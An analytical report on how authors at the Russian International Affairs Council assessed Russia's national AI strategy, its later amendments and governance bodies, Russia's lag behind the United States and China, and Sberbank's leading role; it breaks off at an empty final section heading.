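# The Russian International Affairs Council on Russia's national AI strategy and AI ethics code

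## What is RIAC, and what does Russia's AI strategy say?

The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC) is a foreign policy think tank in Moscow. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered its creation on 2 February 2010. Its founders were the foreign ministry, the ministry of education and science, the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs (an employers' association) and the news agency Interfax. RIAC's authors have written about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2018. Two documents have since framed Russian AI policy: a national strategy, which President Vladimir Putin approved in October 2019, and a voluntary ethics code, first signed in October 2021.

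### RIAC and its Working Paper 44

RIAC is a non-profit partnership whose stated job is to bring officials, academics, business and civic groups together on foreign policy. It is also a tool of public diplomacy, since Medvedev wanted it to add to Russia's soft power. In 2018, when RIAC published its main work on AI, its president was Igor Ivanov, a former foreign minister and former secretary of the Security Council, and its general director was Andrei Kortunov. Its leading figures have also included Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's press secretary. RIAC is close to the state, and its authors are probably well placed to know what officials think, but an essay it publishes is not necessarily government policy or even RIAC's own view.

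RIAC's Working Paper 44, *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("International and Social Consequences of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies"), by Карелов, Карлюк and colleagues (2018), is a 60-page collection of five essays. In a notice at the front, RIAC states that the opinions are solely the authors' personal views and may differ from its own. Sheftelovich wrote about "weak" AI, meaning programs that solve narrow problems. Sergei Karelov wrote about what he calls AI nationalism, in which countries put their own interests first in AI, and AI nationalisation, the merging of state and corporate resources. The other three essays, by Karlyuk, Kolonin and Markotkin, cover whether AI is a boon or a threat, a world without work, and ethics and law.

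Ivanov was the volume's editor-in-chief, and its unsigned introduction comes closest to an editorial position. Its writers dismiss talk of an AI apocalypse as groundless but see a real danger of an arms race. They point out that treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while military AI remains in a "grey zone" of international law. They also doubt that governments will let humanitarian considerations hold them back.

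Working Paper 44 came out a year before the national strategy, so it could anticipate the strategy or argue for something like it, but could not assess it. One of its five authors co-wrote an assessment in 2020, but Carnegie published it, not RIAC.

### The 2019 strategy

Putin approved the strategy on 10 October 2019 through Decree No. 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The decree required the government to add AI to the national Digital Economy programme by 15 December 2019, draw up a federal AI project, report to the president every year, and set aside money in each budget from 2020 to 2030. The strategy is a 59-paragraph annex to the decree and serves as the basis for the AI plans of ministries, regions, state corporations and companies in which the state holds shares.

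The strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and finding solutions without a preset algorithm. Its results on specific tasks must be "at least comparable" to those of human intellectual activity. Taken literally, this requirement excludes a program that does a human task badly. The definition is otherwise very wide, because the "set" includes communications infrastructure and data services as well as software. A year earlier, Sheftelovich used a simpler working definition of AI as a computer program that can solve problems an adult human brain can solve. Sheftelovich also warned that the line between weak and strong AI moves. The board game Go seemed to need strong AI until early 2016, but became a weak-AI problem after the program AlphaGo beat a champion that March.

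The strategy uses the same division. It classes existing machine learning as weak AI and makes strong or general AI, which could think and adapt across different problems as a person does, a goal for basic research. It acknowledges that achieving this goal could have harmful social consequences as well as good ones. Its research priorities include modelling collective decision-making in nature, such as in a bee swarm or an ant hill.

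The strategy lists Russia's strengths as its mathematical schooling, its record in student olympiads, its place among the top ten countries for publications in physics, mathematics and chemistry, and Russian internet services that lead the domestic market. But it also describes a world market in which a few leading players build barriers to keep others out. It concludes that Russia could not join the leading group without the strategy, and that weak development of AI would leave the country behind economically and technologically.

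Seven principles bind everyone who carries the strategy out:

- protection of human rights and liberties, including the right to work;
- security, which rules out using AI to harm people or organisations deliberately;
- transparency, meaning that people can understand how a system reaches its results;
- technological sovereignty;
- close ties between research and industry;
- thrift, meaning that existing policy measures come first;
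- competition between Russian organisations.

Technological sovereignty means that a country can develop and run the technology it needs without depending on foreign suppliers. The decree treats this as a matter of degree, requiring the "necessary level" of Russian self-sufficiency in AI, to be reached partly through the "predominant use" of domestic technology. Neither phrase specifies how much foreign technology is too much. Other paragraphs encourage foreign ties by supporting exports, international conferences, work on open-source libraries and the recruitment of foreign specialists. In 2019, then, sovereignty meant preferring Russian products while staying open to international research.

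The measures fall into six areas, and most have separate goals for 2024 and 2030. In research, the state promises long-term support and better access to computing power and data. By 2024, Russian scientists were to publish more, be cited more and put more of their results to use. In software, Russian specialists were to create open-source libraries with users around the world by 2024, and Russian developers are to be among the global market leaders by 2030.

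Under the strategy, the government is to set common methods for collecting and labelling data, and to build public platforms for speech, medical, weather, industrial and video-surveillance datasets. Russian authorities and organisations get priority access, and the data is to be stored mainly in Russia. Standardised datasets were due on the platforms by 2024, and there should be enough for every urgent AI task by 2030.

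The strategy's boldest goals are for hardware. By 2024, Russia planned to have microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as their global equivalents, along with new high-performance data centres. By 2030, it plans to sell those chips widely at home and abroad and to run specialised data centres on them. Russia also planned to significantly increase the number of people with AI skills by 2024, helped by competitive pay. By 2030, it aims to end the shortage of people with AI skills and have its universities rank among the world's leaders in some areas of AI.

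The strategy takes a permissive approach to regulation, stating that too many rules might significantly slow AI development. It calls for experimental legal regimes, easier access to data (including personal data) and simpler testing. AI systems could make some decisions on behalf of state bodies, except where these might infringe people's rights or where the function concerns public or national safety. The legal conditions were due by 2024 and a flexible regulatory system by 2030. The measures also include ethical rules for human interaction with AI, which the ethics code later addressed.

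CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, found the strategy short on detail. Its analysts criticised the vague measures of progress, the lack of a budget, and the failure to name the leader or members of the responsible government commission. They also considered the absence of defence uses a significant omission, given the Russian military's interest in AI. Most of this criticism is fair. The strategy includes national security among its general goals but no military applications. The measures of progress were vague partly because the drafters left target values to a later action plan. Officials subsequently set numerical targets for some of the aims, such as increasing the number of Russian papers at top-tier AI conferences from 33 in 2019 to 90 in 2024.

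Within weeks, it became partly clear who was in charge. Economic officials and large companies ran Russian AI policy at this stage. On 23 November 2019 the government created an AI subcommittee, according to the Russian Ministry of Economic Development's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its co-chairs were the economic development minister and Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that had also helped to draft the strategy. Companies formed the AI Alliance, whose first members were Sberbank, Yandex, Mail.ru, the telephone company MTS, Gazprom's oil arm and the Russian Direct Investment Fund.

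### The 2024 amendments

Under the strategy's terms, the president should amend it every three years, but the first revision took longer. A legal database's copy of *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (Президент Российской Федерации, 2019), saved in December 2022, still has the original text. In November 2023 Putin announced a new edition, citing the speed of technical change. Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly* quotes him putting research on generative AI and large language models first.

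He signed the amendments, Decree No. 124, on 15 February 2024. DataGuidance's *Russia* lists "large generative models", "artificial intelligence model", "strong artificial intelligence" and "dataset" among the new definitions. The 2019 text had already defined a dataset and described strong AI, but the reference to generative models was new.

The revision changed the strategy's account of Russia's position more than its vocabulary. TASS, the state news agency, reported about 40 pages of changes and quoted from them. The 2019 strategy had named dominant companies as the obstacles. The new text cites "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" in 2022 and 2023, and decisions by such countries to restrict access to AI technology. It also lists shortages of computing capacity, skilled people, domestic AI products and innovative research. The 2019 strategy had set its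 goals for 2024 in these same areas, so the list amounts to an official admission, in the deadline year, that important parts of the plan had fallen short.

The amendments also added figures to the strategy. The first three rows below come from TASS's report of the decree. The rest come from Gateway to Russia's *How AI is developing in Russia*, an article for foreign readers that summarises the strategy without quoting it.

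| Indicator | Baseline | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual volume of AI development services | 12 billion roubles (2022) | at least 60 billion roubles |
| University graduates in AI per year | 3,000 (2022) | 15,500 |
| Citizens' trust in AI | 55% (2022) | at least 80% |
| AI's contribution to GDP | 0.2 trillion roubles (2022) | about 11.2 trillion roubles |
| Investment in AI | 123 billion roubles | 850 billion roubles |
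| Share of economic sectors ready for AI | 12% | up to 95% |

Gateway to Russia adds that 80% of employees should be using AI in their work by 2030, a separate target from the 80% for trust. The Institute of the Information Society, a Russian research body, repeats the 11.2 trillion figure in *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024), but describes the effect as "up to" that amount.

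At the exchange rate TASS used, 60 billion roubles is about $656 million and 11.2 trillion is roughly $122 billion. If both targets are serious, nearly all of the gain has to come from organisations that use AI rather than sell it. The trust target is odd because it measures opinion, which can improve without the systems becoming any more reliable. The 2019 drafters had at least named a cause of distrust: people cannot see how neural networks reach their results.

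### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Most of the later changes concern who runs the policy. In June 2025 the government announced an AI Development Centre to identify successful projects and spread them, with Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko as coordinator, according to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025). By February 2026 Putin had also ordered a national plan for introducing generative AI, according to a report from a State Council commission meeting (IIS, 2026).

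The larger step came on 26 February 2026, when Putin created a presidential commission on AI, now the top body in AI policy. TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development* describes its job as coordinating federal bodies, the central bank and the regions. Gref and the economic development minister have seats, as they would have had in 2019. The text of the 2019 strategy left out defence, but the commission also includes the defence minister and Alexander Bortnikov, head of the FSB, the domestic security service. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief defense minister and his ex bodyguard to newly* (2026) adds that the commission must analyse the "key risks and threats" of AI and coordinate measures to "neutralize" them, and that every region had to set up a similar body by 1 June 2026.

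A government subcommittee under Grigorenko ranks below the commission and deals with the use of AI in the economy, social services and public administration. In *The Russian government has established a subcommittee on the development and implementation*, the law firm KKMP describes the result as a three-tier system covering federal and regional government and law enforcement, with the presidential commission as its "unified headquarters".

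Technological sovereignty has meanwhile moved from a principle towards a legal category. In July 2026 Putin signed a law on large foundation models, summarised in Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law covers general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), a low threshold by current standards. It creates two classes, "sovereign" and "national" models, whose data must be processed in Russia with the participation of Russian companies. The government may decide in which sensitive areas, such as state information systems, only these models are allowed. This is considerably firmer than the 2019 wording, "predominant use", because officials can now exclude foreign models altogether for some purposes.

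On 26 November 2026, at an AI conference in Moscow, Putin proposed updating the strategy and approving a national action plan. Балакирев (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, quotes a sentence that refers to a strategy "designed to run until 2036", and Парламентская газета's *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ* (2026) gives the same year. The 2019 strategy and its 2024 revision both run to 2030, so the update would presumably extend it by six years.

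Putin said he wanted people and autonomous systems to work together as smoothly as possible, with management, production and social services rebuilt around that. *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略* (栾, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, gives details from the Kremlin's website. Putin wants more reliable data digitised for training Russian models, better conditions for investment in them, and wider use of AI in research. Every mobile operating system in Russia would have to offer a settings page where users can choose an AI model, including Russian ones. He proposed that the state and private investors build data centres together, and that the law define which actions an AI agent may not take without human control.

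## How far behind the United States and China did RIAC authors place Russia?

Sergei Karelov and Nikolai Markotkin, two of Working Paper 44's five contributors, wrote about Russia's position in AI in 2018. Karelov put Russia outside the leading group but thought it might still compete in military AI. Markotkin, writing about the wider economy, was more pessimistic. In a 2020 Carnegie article, he and the journalist Elena Chernenko concluded that Russia could not catch up with the United States or China. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports that conclusion and suggests that they were too hopeful about Russia's strengths.

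### Karelov's two leaders

In an essay for a collection he wrote with colleagues, Karelov argued that only the United States and China lead in AI and that every other country is an outsider. He accepted that France, Germany, India and South Korea are far more advanced than poor countries, but still expected all of them to become "AI colonies" that supply the two leaders with data, much as earlier colonies supplied gold and silver.

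His evidence includes a chart of research papers on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) from 2012 to 2016. The United States and China are far above the other countries shown (England, Australia, Canada, Japan and Germany), and Russia does not appear.

He also used an index of AI potential that follows the method of a 2018 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The index takes each country's share of the world total on several indicators, averages the shares within four factors, then averages the four results.

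| Factor | What the index counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of programmable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; share of a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in AI companies and start-ups | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Mean of the four factors | 17 | 33 |

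On this measure China had about half the potential of the United States. It was ahead only in data, because it has more mobile phone users. Without that factor, China would score about 16 and the United States about 42.

Karelov nevertheless judged the United States and China roughly level. He preferred the findings of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. After hearings in March 2017, the commission's experts compared nine technologies and found rough parity in AI, quantum information science and high-performance computing. They put the United States ahead in four others, including cloud computing, and China ahead in commercial drones and exascale computing, the next generation of supercomputers.

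Karelov thought the Oxford index was too civilian because it left out three military factors. The first was that China gave autonomous systems and AI top priority in its long-term weapons plans. The second was that it aimed to overtake US forces in "intelligent" weapons by skipping stages of development. The third was that it wanted to use AI to speed up work on "trump card" weapons, which exploit a stronger enemy's worst vulnerabilities. These are all plans and priorities, so they are weak evidence of what China could already do in 2018.

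He added that many experts expected China to win within a decade because it had already collected four times as much data as the United States. But he predicted a duopoly for the near future, and that prediction has held up well. Eight years later, the Gaidar Institute, an economic research institute in Moscow, published Kirill Chernovol's comment *The U.S. and China have formed a duopoly* (2026). Chernovol expects the two countries to keep their lead in generative AI because most others cannot afford the computing investment needed to catch up.

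### Russia as a "special outsider"

Karelov did not want to leave Russia among the ordinary outsiders. He called it a "special outsider" and gave two reasons, both military.

One came from "The Algorithms of August", a 2018 *Foreign Policy* article by the American political scientist Michael Horowitz. It discusses a scenario in which countries behind in AI gain a military advantage over the leaders. According to Karelov, Horowitz singled out Russia as a country that could, like China, compete for the lead. Karelov did not explain how this would happen, and he left the scenario out of his own forecast, which covered only the outcomes he considered most likely.

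Karelov's other reason was Russia's habit of answering geopolitical challenges asymmetrically, combined with the Soviet Union's scientific and technological legacy, which he thought was still considerable. An asymmetric response is a cheaper way to cancel a rival's advantage than matching it weapon for weapon. He believed this combination could have serious consequences where AI is used with new kinds of weapons, from hypersonic missiles to electronic jamming. He also mentioned quantum computing and an unspecified "something else" that might change the military balance.

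Karelov offered little evidence for this view. He gave no Russian figures for computing power, researchers, companies or investment, although he had all of these for China and the United States. He did write that the question needed its own expert study, since even the best existing work on technology and Russian security touched on it only in passing. "Special outsider" is best read as a hypothesis about weapons, not about Russian companies, universities or consumer products.

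### Markotkin on the Russian economy

In his essay on automation and jobs in the same volume, Markotkin judges Russia by how ready its economy was to use new technology. He was then a RIAC programme manager for relations with the media and government bodies. Karelov came from outside RIAC and was the founder and chief technology officer of Witology.

According to Markotkin, labour productivity in Russia was less than half the US level and, by some estimates, below the world average. Much of the workforce did routine, low-skilled jobs that machines could take over. He saw the same risk for the country's millions of bureaucrats and clerks. Russians were much better educated than people in developing countries, but he thought the economy could hardly be called high-tech.

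Markotkin described backward industry and the decline of Russian engineering as a "time bomb". Universities mostly trained engineers to keep existing machines running. Few learned to design new ones, although he considered design engineers much safer from automation. Russian engineers still had a limited capacity for innovation, but industry had little demand even for that.

This is in tension with Karelov's faith in the Soviet legacy. The two views can both be true if the legacy survived in weapons research and decayed in civilian industry, but neither author discussed the other's argument. Markotkin's point about demand also matters for the strategy that followed a year later, because much of a state's spending on research and training is wasted if manufacturers do not want new technology.

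Markotkin expected the state to act, and thought a mass programme of robots and AI was possible because it would fit the leadership's stated plans to modernise the economy. But a country that is catching up might install more primitive technology than richer countries use, and weak trade unions and widespread informal work could make the social effects harsher than in the West. He called for reforming education, especially technical education, and for targeted help for the most vulnerable workers, drawing on Russia's experience of factory closures in single-industry towns. If nothing changed, he warned, Russia risked becoming a kind of reservation for "yesterday's technologies", with a rapidly marginalised population.

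### The 2020 article

Markotkin returned to the subject with Chernenko in the Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (5 August 2020). Carnegie did not give either writer's post, but an undated directory on RIAC's website lists Markotkin as a "RIAC Expert". The PIR Center, a Russian security think tank where Chernenko sits on the board, describes her in its profile *Elena Chernenko* as a special correspondent of the newspaper *Kommersant*. The article therefore shows what one RIAC author thought about the strategy and cannot be counted as RIAC's assessment.

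International AI rankings used different methods, and many left Russia out, so the two authors used separate indicators. Russia had three of the world's 500 most powerful computers, while the United States had 117 and China had 228. The count of AI start-ups was 6,903 for the United States, 1,013 for China and only 168 for Russia.

They doubted the start-up figures from the data company Tracxn because its list included "start-ups" that were 20 or 30 years old. They also pointed out that large established companies dominate AI in Russia, which partly explains why there are so few new ones. A draft Russian road map counted 400 companies working on AI in total.

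The supercomputer figures also have limits, since they count machines regardless of size or use. China had almost twice as many supercomputers as the United States, but the United States had almost seven times as many start-ups as China, so which country leads depends on the indicator. The United States had at least 39 times as many of each as Russia, a gap too large for a few mislabelled companies to explain.

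The article lists several Russian strengths:

- **Education.** Sixteen Russian universities were among the 684 best in the world for computer science, although only Moscow State University and ITMO in St Petersburg made the top 100.
- **Business use.** In a Microsoft study, 30% of Russian companies were actively introducing AI, the highest share of any country studied and well above the average of 22.3%.
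- **Driverless vehicles.** Yandex and others had tested cars in Moscow and Tatarstan since 2019, and the government had extended the trials to eleven more regions. Even so, Russia ranked 22nd of 25 countries for readiness.
- **Computing.** Sberbank's Christofari, a supercomputer designed for AI, was the 29th most powerful in the world when it was launched in 2019.
- **The military.** Russia had more than 1,900 drones in 2018, and several state arms companies were working on AI weapons.

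The military evidence is the hardest to weigh. Markotkin and Chernenko acknowledged that secrecy made the use of AI difficult to assess, and they relied largely on officials' statements. A drone is not necessarily an AI system either, since a person may fly it by remote control.

The RIAC authors wrote that Russia "essentially has no chance" of catching up with the United States and China, even if it made AI its highest priority. They thought it unlikely to become one of the international leaders in the short or medium term, the goal set in the national strategy. But they believed that under favourable conditions, with sensible investment and good use of its programmers and large technology companies, Russia could become a "serious player" and a local leader in some areas.

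Other assessments from the time were similar. In *The Outsider*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, Nocetti (2020) blamed Russia's lag on low investment, emigration, political pressure on private companies and dependence on foreign technology, but expected Moscow to keep some niches of expertise. The NTI Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence, which is backed by the Russian state, also found in its *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (2021) that the country's AI industry lagged behind others.

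### How the judgements look in 2025 and 2026

An undated summary of an analysis on RIAC's AI project page gives a verdict close to the one in the Carnegie article. It states that Russia "cannot hope to aspire for global leadership" with its current lag in "super-deep" neural network models, presumably meaning very large ones. This statement is plainer than anything in Karelov's essay and makes no exception for weapons.

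Recent comparisons also place Russia behind. In March 2025, CSET's *While the US and China compete for AI dominance* (2025) highlighted a report that Sberbank's flagship model, GigaChat MAX, trailed American and Chinese models. A Wall Street Journal report from around the end of that year, republished as To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, said the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate models. Even older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini ranked higher, though a Russian model should have had an advantage in a Russian-language test. Russia also came 28th of 36 countries in a Stanford University comparison of national AI sectors.

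Estimates of how many months or years Russia lags vary widely. Russian industry leaders put the gap at about six months, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), which cites *Kommersant*. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive who left after the invasion, told the Wall Street Journal that Russia was "years behind". Industry leaders have a reason to understate the gap because their companies want customers, while Podorozhnyy may want to overstate it to justify leaving. The two estimates may also measure different things. Some leading Russian models build on Chinese open-source ones, so a company could release a fairly recent model even if Russia were still years away from training an equally good one without outside help.

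Hardware is Russia's clearest weakness. Before the war, Russia relied on foreign technology to design chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made some of the best Russian designs. In 2022 the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan banned exports to Russia of advanced chips and the means of making them. To Vima reports that Russia's imports in 2024 of graphics processors and other chips essential for AI were 84% below their pre-war level. Russia can still buy some through intermediaries, but buying them at scale is difficult. Russian manufacturers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030, while American companies are already moving to 2 nanometres, several generations ahead.

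Chernovol is more positive about computing power. In the comment from the Gaidar Institute, he described Russia as a potential "secondary AI power", with national providers running as many cloud clusters with AI chips as those in Singapore or Japan. This looks like an improvement on 2020, when Japan had 29 of the top 500 supercomputers and Russia had three. But the comparison doesn't account for the size of the clusters, so it is weak evidence of progress given the fall in chip imports.

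Emigration has damaged the strength that Markotkin and Chernenko relied on most. Russian officials say at least 100,000 information technology specialists left in 2022 and have not returned. The labour ministry expects a shortage of over 400,000 by 2030. Anna Fedosova, a Russian entrepreneur now in Prague, estimated in the same Wall Street Journal report that 70% to 80% of the most talented AI workers had gone, though that is one person's impression.

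The large technology companies have suffered as well. Shares in VK, which runs Russia's main social network, lost more than 80% of their value in five years, according to Kiselev's *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Carnegie, 2026). Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius, a Netherlands-based company with a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power. Kiselev considers GigaChat and similar products niche goods for the domestic market, particularly the state.

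Kiselev blames Russia's lag on weak property rights, the lack of independent courts and the concentration of political power. This helps explain Markotkin's observation in 2018 that Russian industry had little use for its engineers' ideas. But Kiselev goes too far in arguing that regimes in which a small circle holds all the power are "destined for technological stagnation". China is a counterexample, and Kiselev himself names the Chinese company DeepSeek among those transforming the world economy. Sanctions, the loss of staff and a small market probably explain at least as much of Russia's present position as the causes Kiselev lists.

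The prediction that Russia could lead in some areas has more support, though not much. In 2026 Gateway House, an Indian think tank, cited a Russian neuromorphic chip, whose circuits imitate nerve cells, and a medical AI platform used in 2,000 hospitals across 74 regions. It also reported that more than 52% of large Russian organisations were introducing AI. Yet Herman Gref of Sberbank said in 2025 that the vast majority of Russian industries were "millions of light years away from AI". Wide use at home is an achievement, but it does not make Russia a leader abroad, and even Gateway House did not consider Russia a contender at the American or Chinese level.

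Karelov's division of the world into two leaders and a crowd of outsiders also doesn't show how far Russia is behind other outsiders. In the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, Pomozova and Litvak (2025) treat Russia's "significant lag" behind the European Union, as well as the United States and China, as a fact.

It is still unclear whether Karelov was right to make an exception for military AI, because the relevant programmes are secret. Nocetti found that the authorities had handed large parts of AI development to the armed forces and the arms industry, partly for asymmetric use, where Karelov expected Russia to be dangerous. But the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* indicates that military AI also depends on foreign hardware. If so, the export bans that hold back Russia's civilian models also threaten the one area in which Karelov thought Russia might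 compete.

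## Did RIAC authors favour technological sovereignty and state-led development?

RIAC authors mostly predicted or described state involvement rather than campaigning for it. In 2018 Karelov expected governments everywhere to draw AI companies into national service, and he thought the most likely outcome was a major war. Two years later Markotkin and Chernenko described Russian AI policy as controlled by large companies. RIAC's website has leaned towards China since the 2022 sanctions, but the items found there contain little about Russia's AI policy.

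### Karelov's argument, step by step

Karelov compared the more than 20 national AI plans published by the end of August 2018 and found the same two trends in all of them. One was AI nationalism, a term that Ian Hogarth had popularised in an essay that June. Countries that used to favour open platforms, an international division of labour and the free movement of talent were now putting their own economic and military interests first. The other was AI nationalisation, in which the state and private firms pool their resources, adopt new AI at the same pace and work towards national advantage abroad, without the state having to buy shares in the firms.

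Karelov thought AI nationalism had two causes, and the first was very high expectations. Politicians and military officers believed AI would be as widely useful as electricity and would lead to new kinds of weapons, as stealth technology had. Many officers also took seriously the unproven idea that AI could tip nuclear deterrence in their own country's favour. Karelov stressed that these expectations were extrapolations and bore little relation to what AI could do in 2018. But he thought the rivalry, once started, would continue for some time even if progress disappointed everyone.

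The second cause was "technological entanglement", an idea he drew from a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Globalisation has tied together the interests and resources of international companies working on technology with both civilian and military uses. His main example was the United States, where private companies drive AI. Giants such as Alphabet, Google's parent, had opened AI laboratories in China and hired thousands of Chinese specialists. Chinese investors held large stakes in promising Silicon Valley firms, and thousands of Chinese students attended the best American universities.

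Karelov wrote that entanglement makes technological sovereignty almost disappear, because if even the leading country cannot stop its technology from reaching its main rival, no country fully controls its own. In his account, losing this control makes governments want it more, and he did not argue that they should stop wanting it. He expected them to protect "national champions" and to restrict exports, patent transfers, mergers, foreign investment, the movement of researchers and even the open publication of research. He named China, the United States, India, Britain and France as countries that had already declared some form of AI nationalism. Russia, which had no AI strategy yet, was not on the list.

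"Almost disappears" is too strong for hardware. Ideas and researchers cross borders easily, but only a handful of factories make advanced chips. The export bans of 2022 showed that a few governments acting together can sharply cut a country's supply. Entanglement left Russia exposed to the countries that controlled the factories, and those countries kept a good deal of power.

The next step in Karelov's argument is AI nationalisation. He credited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which combined the interests and resources of private business and state bodies, with bringing the country almost level with the United States within a few years. He concluded that other countries had no choice but to do the same. This is the weakest step in the argument, because his own essay offers other explanations for China's rise, including its huge stock of data, its protected home market and its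 acquisition of American technology by purchase, pressure and theft. If those mattered more than fusion, copying the policy would not help other countries catch up.

Karelov argued that countries that become "AI colonies" can hope only for financial help and a civilising spirit in return for their data. He saw European countries trying to avoid this by combining what their own specialists called "little drops of brilliance". He called Russia a "special outsider", but considered it an exception only on military grounds.

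### What he predicted and what he recommended

He therefore thought globalisation might stop altogether and give way to "global balkanisation". A mixture of authoritarian and democratic government, which he thought China had already adopted, would probably spread around the world. The leaders' arms race would then end either in a war so destructive that people would fight the next one with sticks and stones, or with a strong AI disposing of both sides. He considered war far more likely.

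Karelov gave Russia no advice on whether to pursue technological sovereignty or state-led development. He came closest when he said that other countries had to follow China, but this described the pressure on them without endorsing the result.

Karelov's examples suggest he disliked where the trend was going. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to classify images from drones, after about 4,000 of its 85,000 employees signed a petition. Karelov contrasted this with the view of Sandro Gaycken, a NATO adviser, who complained of "naive hippies" in Silicon Valley and wanted start-ups built into large corporations. Karelov compared a system in which specialists work wherever the military sends them to the *sharashki*, Stalin's prison laboratories. He added that China already worked this way and that the United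 States might too, if its leaders declared a serious enough threat.

Kolonin, another contributor to Working Paper 44, did make recommendations, which combined state funding with openness. Kolonin wanted governments to fund research on explainable AI, whose decisions people can inspect, and on ways to give AI systems values and goals that humans can control. He also wanted more open-source AI, incentives for the owners of closed systems to publish their code, and mass education funded by AI profits. These proposals are close to the opposite of AI nationalism. Markotkin proposed a role for the state in education and in helping displaced workers, but did not propose that it run the industry.

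### Sberbank's plan and its money

In their 2020 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Markotkin and Chernenko concluded that the commercial interests of large technology companies, not start-ups, would drive Russian AI in the near future. Sberbank had the central role. Its head, Gref, was a driving force behind the national strategy, and the bank coordinated the drafting, in which Yandex, Mail.ru and Gazprom Neft took part. Sberbank also wrote a road map for AI under a government contract.

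The companies that had helped to write the strategy launched the AI Alliance on 9 November 2019, at a conference that Putin attended. The alliance was to coordinate business and scientists in carrying out the strategy, and to lobby for simpler rules on introducing AI. It also sought a say for business in the development of driverless transport and in laws on industrial and personal data.

The road map called for 244 billion roubles up to 2024. Sberbank planned to provide 112 billion and the federal budget 91 billion, which left about 40 billion for others, such as the Russian Direct Investment Fund. Markotkin and Chernenko called these sums unique for Russian science, and set them beside foreign plans:

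| Country | Spending or plan | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Road map to 2024, all sources | 244 billion roubles (about $3.8 billion) |
| Russia | Federal budget's part of the road map | 91 billion roubles (about $1.4 billion) |
| United States | Government AI research, 2020 alone | $4.9 billion |
| United States | Venture capital for AI start-ups, 2018 alone | over $8 billion |
| China | AI fund under consideration in Tianjin | $16 billion |
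| China | AI industrial park in Beijing | $2.1 billion |
| Britain | Plan announced in 2018 | £1 billion ($1.3 billion) |
| Germany | Plan to 2025 | €3 billion ($3.3 billion) |

Markotkin and Chernenko concluded that Russia was far behind the two leaders, with China spending tens of billions of dollars a year, but "quite comparable" with other advanced countries. The second comparison is only partly right, because the Russian total includes Sberbank's money, whereas the British and German figures are public plans that private investors were expected to match. In public money alone, Russia was roughly level with Britain and had less than half of Germany's sum. They also warned that state investment and grants could not properly replace venture capital.

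Planned funding also shrank quickly. Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2020), in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, traced the road map's total funding from 392 billion roubles in October 2019 to 244 billion four months later. The whole cut came from money outside the state budget, which fell from 335 billion to 152 billion, while the government's planned share rose. A separate federal AI project, also drafted by Sberbank, was originally to receive 90.5 billion roubles of federal money through 2024. By August 2020, after the pandemic had hit the economy, this had fallen to 29.4 billion, and in September officials proposed 16.5 billion for 2021 to 2023.

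### State or corporate?

The state owns half of Sberbank's shares, so the bank's leadership of AI policy can look like either state control or corporate influence. Petrella and colleagues argue that Russia was unique because state-owned firms led its AI development, rather than the government or private companies. Private companies led in the United States and China, though the Chinese ones followed government guidance.

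In March 2018 the defence ministry published a more conventional state-led plan. Its ten points put government bodies in charge, including a national AI centre and a military research campus on the Black Sea. Petrella and colleagues suggest that some Kremlin officials may have chosen Sberbank so that the military and security services would not have sole control of AI. Gref's success in modernising the old Soviet-style bank also counted in Sberbank's favour.

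Loyalty also mattered. Yandex was the obvious technical leader, but the Kremlin distrusted it because it was private and had Americans on its board. Yandex contributed to the national strategy but did not apply to write a road map for any of the government's priority technologies. In November 2019 it agreed to create a foundation to represent the Kremlin's interests, which would have two seats on Yandex's board and the power to block sales of more than 10% of Yandex's shares.

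The spending plan shows how far Sberbank's interests and the state's had merged. Of the plan's 112 billion roubles, the bank intended to put almost 55 billion into AI for its own business, compared with 13 billion for scientific research. The 55 billion counted as national investment in AI, though Petrella and colleagues think Sberbank would probably have made many of these investments anyway. They also found little visible cooperation within the AI Alliance, apart from successful lobbying for "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test technology under relaxed rules.

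The fairest description of Sberbank's role is therefore "state-owned but commercially motivated". This partly matches Karelov's idea of AI nationalisation, since state and corporate resources did merge. But he expected governments to redirect companies towards geopolitical and military goals, whereas in Russia a company largely set the government's goals. Sberbank helped write the national strategy, which also guides state-controlled companies, including Sberbank itself.

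### RIAC's pages after the 2022 sanctions

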